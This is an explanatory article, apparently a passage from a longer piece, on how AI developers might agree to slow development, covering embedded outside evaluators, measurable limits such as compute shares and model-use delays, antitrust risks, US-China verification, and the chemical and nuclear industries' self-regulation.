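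The accord does little to show developers how fast their rivals are moving. If an auditor reports only to Anthropic's board, OpenAI learns nothing new about Anthropic's pace. However, Gan's model doesn't include a board committee that could stop a training run after a bad audit. The accord could slow development in that way, though his summary of it includes no requirement that a committee act.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

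Anthropic put its own commitment into practice within about five weeks. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing the content.

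This took some negotiation. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, both wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. A source said Anthropic had since become more open. Its other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing a risk report's section on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

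Mowshowitz called the original commitment excellent but thinks developers have not kept all of it. He writes that even a company with nothing else to hide has intellectual property to protect. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the models' design partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. The METR team is not even allowed to share what it learns with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

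These precautions protect Anthropic's secrets, but an agreement on pace depends on rivals learning whether Anthropic has kept to it. METR could publish a statement that Anthropic had stayed within an agreed limit without revealing how the company trained its models. But developers have not yet agreed on a limit, and Anthropic treats details of its training and computing power as commercially sensitive. Any agreement would need to specify which of those details an evaluator could use to accuse a company of cheating.

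Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change its practices. METR works at Anthropic's invitation, and its strongest means of pressure is publicity. Still, Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that banking supervision also began by agreement among the banks and became binding only later, through legislation.

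### What a limit could measure

An agreement to "slow down" is too vague for an evaluator to check. The AI Futures Project has proposed four limits that are more precise. Gan describes them and what an outsider would need to observe to check them.

| Limit | Example | What an outsider has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All computing power serves customers | That none of it trains or improves models |
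| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | How the developer classifies its computing |
| Delay before using new models in AI research | Nine months | Which model the researchers use |
| Maximum risk | 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself |

A pause is probably the simplest to understand and the hardest to get companies to accept. The minimum shares would let them continue, but with only 5% of their computing power for making models more capable. This would slow them far less than a pause. In Gan's scenario, racing developers use 50%, but cutting computing power slows research much less than proportionally, so his formula gives a takeoff period of about 33 months instead of 18. The limit would also loosen over time. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so after about 20 months, 5% would equal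 what 50% was at the start.

Developers could also argue about what counts as safety research. Work that makes a model follow instructions better, for example, can make it both safer and more useful. The requirement to publish helps a little, because a company that disguised its best capability research as safety research would have to share that research with its competitors.

The delay on new models is aimed at the problem that worried Amodei most, AI that speeds up its own development. Developers could keep training larger models but would have to wait before using them to build the next ones. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new model this way.

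A risk limit most directly addresses what people care about, but 1% a month would be generous even if assessors estimated the risk correctly. If three companies each stayed exactly at that limit for a year, the combined chance of catastrophe would be about 30%.

Amodei's November essay also proposes speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Within about two months of asking companies to coordinate, he was asking for a law that would bind them to these limits and provide for embedded evaluators, audits and some form of pacing. "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," he wrote, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes.

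### Antitrust law

Competitors who agree to delay better products may be breaking the law. American antitrust law forbids competitors from fixing prices or dividing up customers, and courts condemn such agreements without considering their benefits. Courts judge many other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

According to Gan, Justice Department guidance applies the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and to companies that develop standards together. A shared safety test would fit that category fairly well. A joint promise to hold back research is riskier because it resembles an agreement to limit what customers can buy. Gan thinks the law should distinguish limits on research from agreements on prices or output, but he doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. He also cites a law firm's warning that the regular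 meetings planned under the White House Accord could raise antitrust concerns.

A case from the car industry shows why AI developers might worry about antitrust law. In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet stricter emissions standards than the Trump administration wanted. The Justice Department investigated whether the companies had illegally coordinated with one another, but closed the investigation a few months later without taking action. An administration that opposed an AI slowdown could likewise investigate developers that agreed to one.

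Developers could each announce their own limit and say that it applies only while the others have similar ones. This is legally safer than a private deal, but courts can still infer an agreement from companies' behaviour. Legislation would deal with the problem better, because companies that obey a legal limit don't need to agree on one. Amodei accepted in September that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

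There is also good reason to be suspicious of such agreements under antitrust law. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect existing companies and their profits. An agreement among today's leading developers would be easier to defend if it limited only the most capable models and left smaller companies free to catch up.

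### Developers outside the agreement

An American agreement would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei still relies on export controls to keep them behind, and wants to make it harder to steal or copy American models. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Amodei considers the more ambitious forms of global agreement unlikely.

The choice of limit also depends on whether China joins. A risk limit that only the leading country adopts can increase the global risk, because it slows that country down mostly near the end. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan finds that the delay on new models has the same problem. Minimum shares of computing power avoid much of it because they spread the slowdown over the whole period.

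The United States and China have taken a small step towards cooperation. After a Chinese state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. A hotline could help after an accident, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

The AI Futures Project has described a much more ambitious agreement, called Plan A. Under it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause development in 2035 when AI had reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only at sites inspectors had checked.

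Gan finds that such a pause becomes harder to maintain the longer it lasts. Both countries stop improving their models but continue to build data centres. If one then cheats, it can advance much faster than it could have at the start, so the other has less time to notice and respond. In his example, the country that is behind needs 12 months to reach the leader's level when the pause begins, but less than six months after two years. Once this catch-up time falls below about 6.9 months, the inspections needed to deter cheating burden the countries more than the agreement benefits them.

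That happens after 19 months. If inspections cost half as much, the pause could last almost 32 months, but if they cost twice as much, the pause could not work even at the start. Plan A's pause would last 60 months. These figures depend on assumptions about how much each country values cooperation, so they can't show that Plan A would fail. They suggest that negotiators should try to limit new chips as well as new models, because growth in computing power leaves less time to respond.

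The same difficulty applies to an agreement between American companies. They would have even less time to detect cheating, because they are so closely matched and each has enough computing power to speed up quickly. Evaluators who visited once a quarter might discover the cheating only after it had succeeded.

Amodei gives three reasons not to stop AI development: authoritarian states might develop the technology first, the benefits are large, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. A verified agreement with China would remove only the first. Mowshowitz wants him to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he wouldn't, China is not the main reason he opposes a pause.

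### Two industries that policed themselves

Other industries have tried to regulate themselves after a disaster. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Canadian chemical industry started a programme called Responsible Care the following year, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988. Members had to commit to principles and codes on matters such as plant safety and pollution. But in its early years the programme had no mandatory outside inspections and no effective penalties.

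In 2000 the management researchers Andrew King and Michael Lenox used federal records of toxic emissions to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety and environmental programme, with other chemical companies. They found no evidence that the programme had made its members improve faster, and some evidence that members had improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join, and could benefit from the programme's name while continuing much as before. This comparison would not show any effect on the industry as a whole, since the programme might also have led companies outside it to improve. The American trade association later required members to get outside certification.

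The nuclear industry did better. In 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but it has shared them with the industry's chief executives at an annual meeting, so an executive whose company ran a plant badly had to face his peers. The industry's insurer also considers the inspections when it sets premiums.

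Even this was not always enough. INPO repeatedly criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been asleep on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a severe criticism of its leaders, and the chairman and president left soon afterwards. The company acted on the problems INPO had raised only after a government regulator had closed the plant.

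The White House Accord is closer to early Responsible Care than to INPO, although it includes outside auditors from the beginning. To work more like INPO, it would need someone who could penalize developers for bad audit results. Insurers could charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. Congress could give a regulator the power to stop a training run, which would also make developers take private criticism more seriously.

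The hardest part of INPO to copy is its openness among companies. Most nuclear operators sold electricity in separate territories, so they lost nothing by telling each other how to run a plant safely. They also knew that another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. AI developers share that concern, but they compete for the same customers. If METR presented its findings on Anthropic to rival leaders, including Altman, Hassabis and Musk, they would learn how to make their own models safer, but also which weaknesses to point out to Anthropic's customers.
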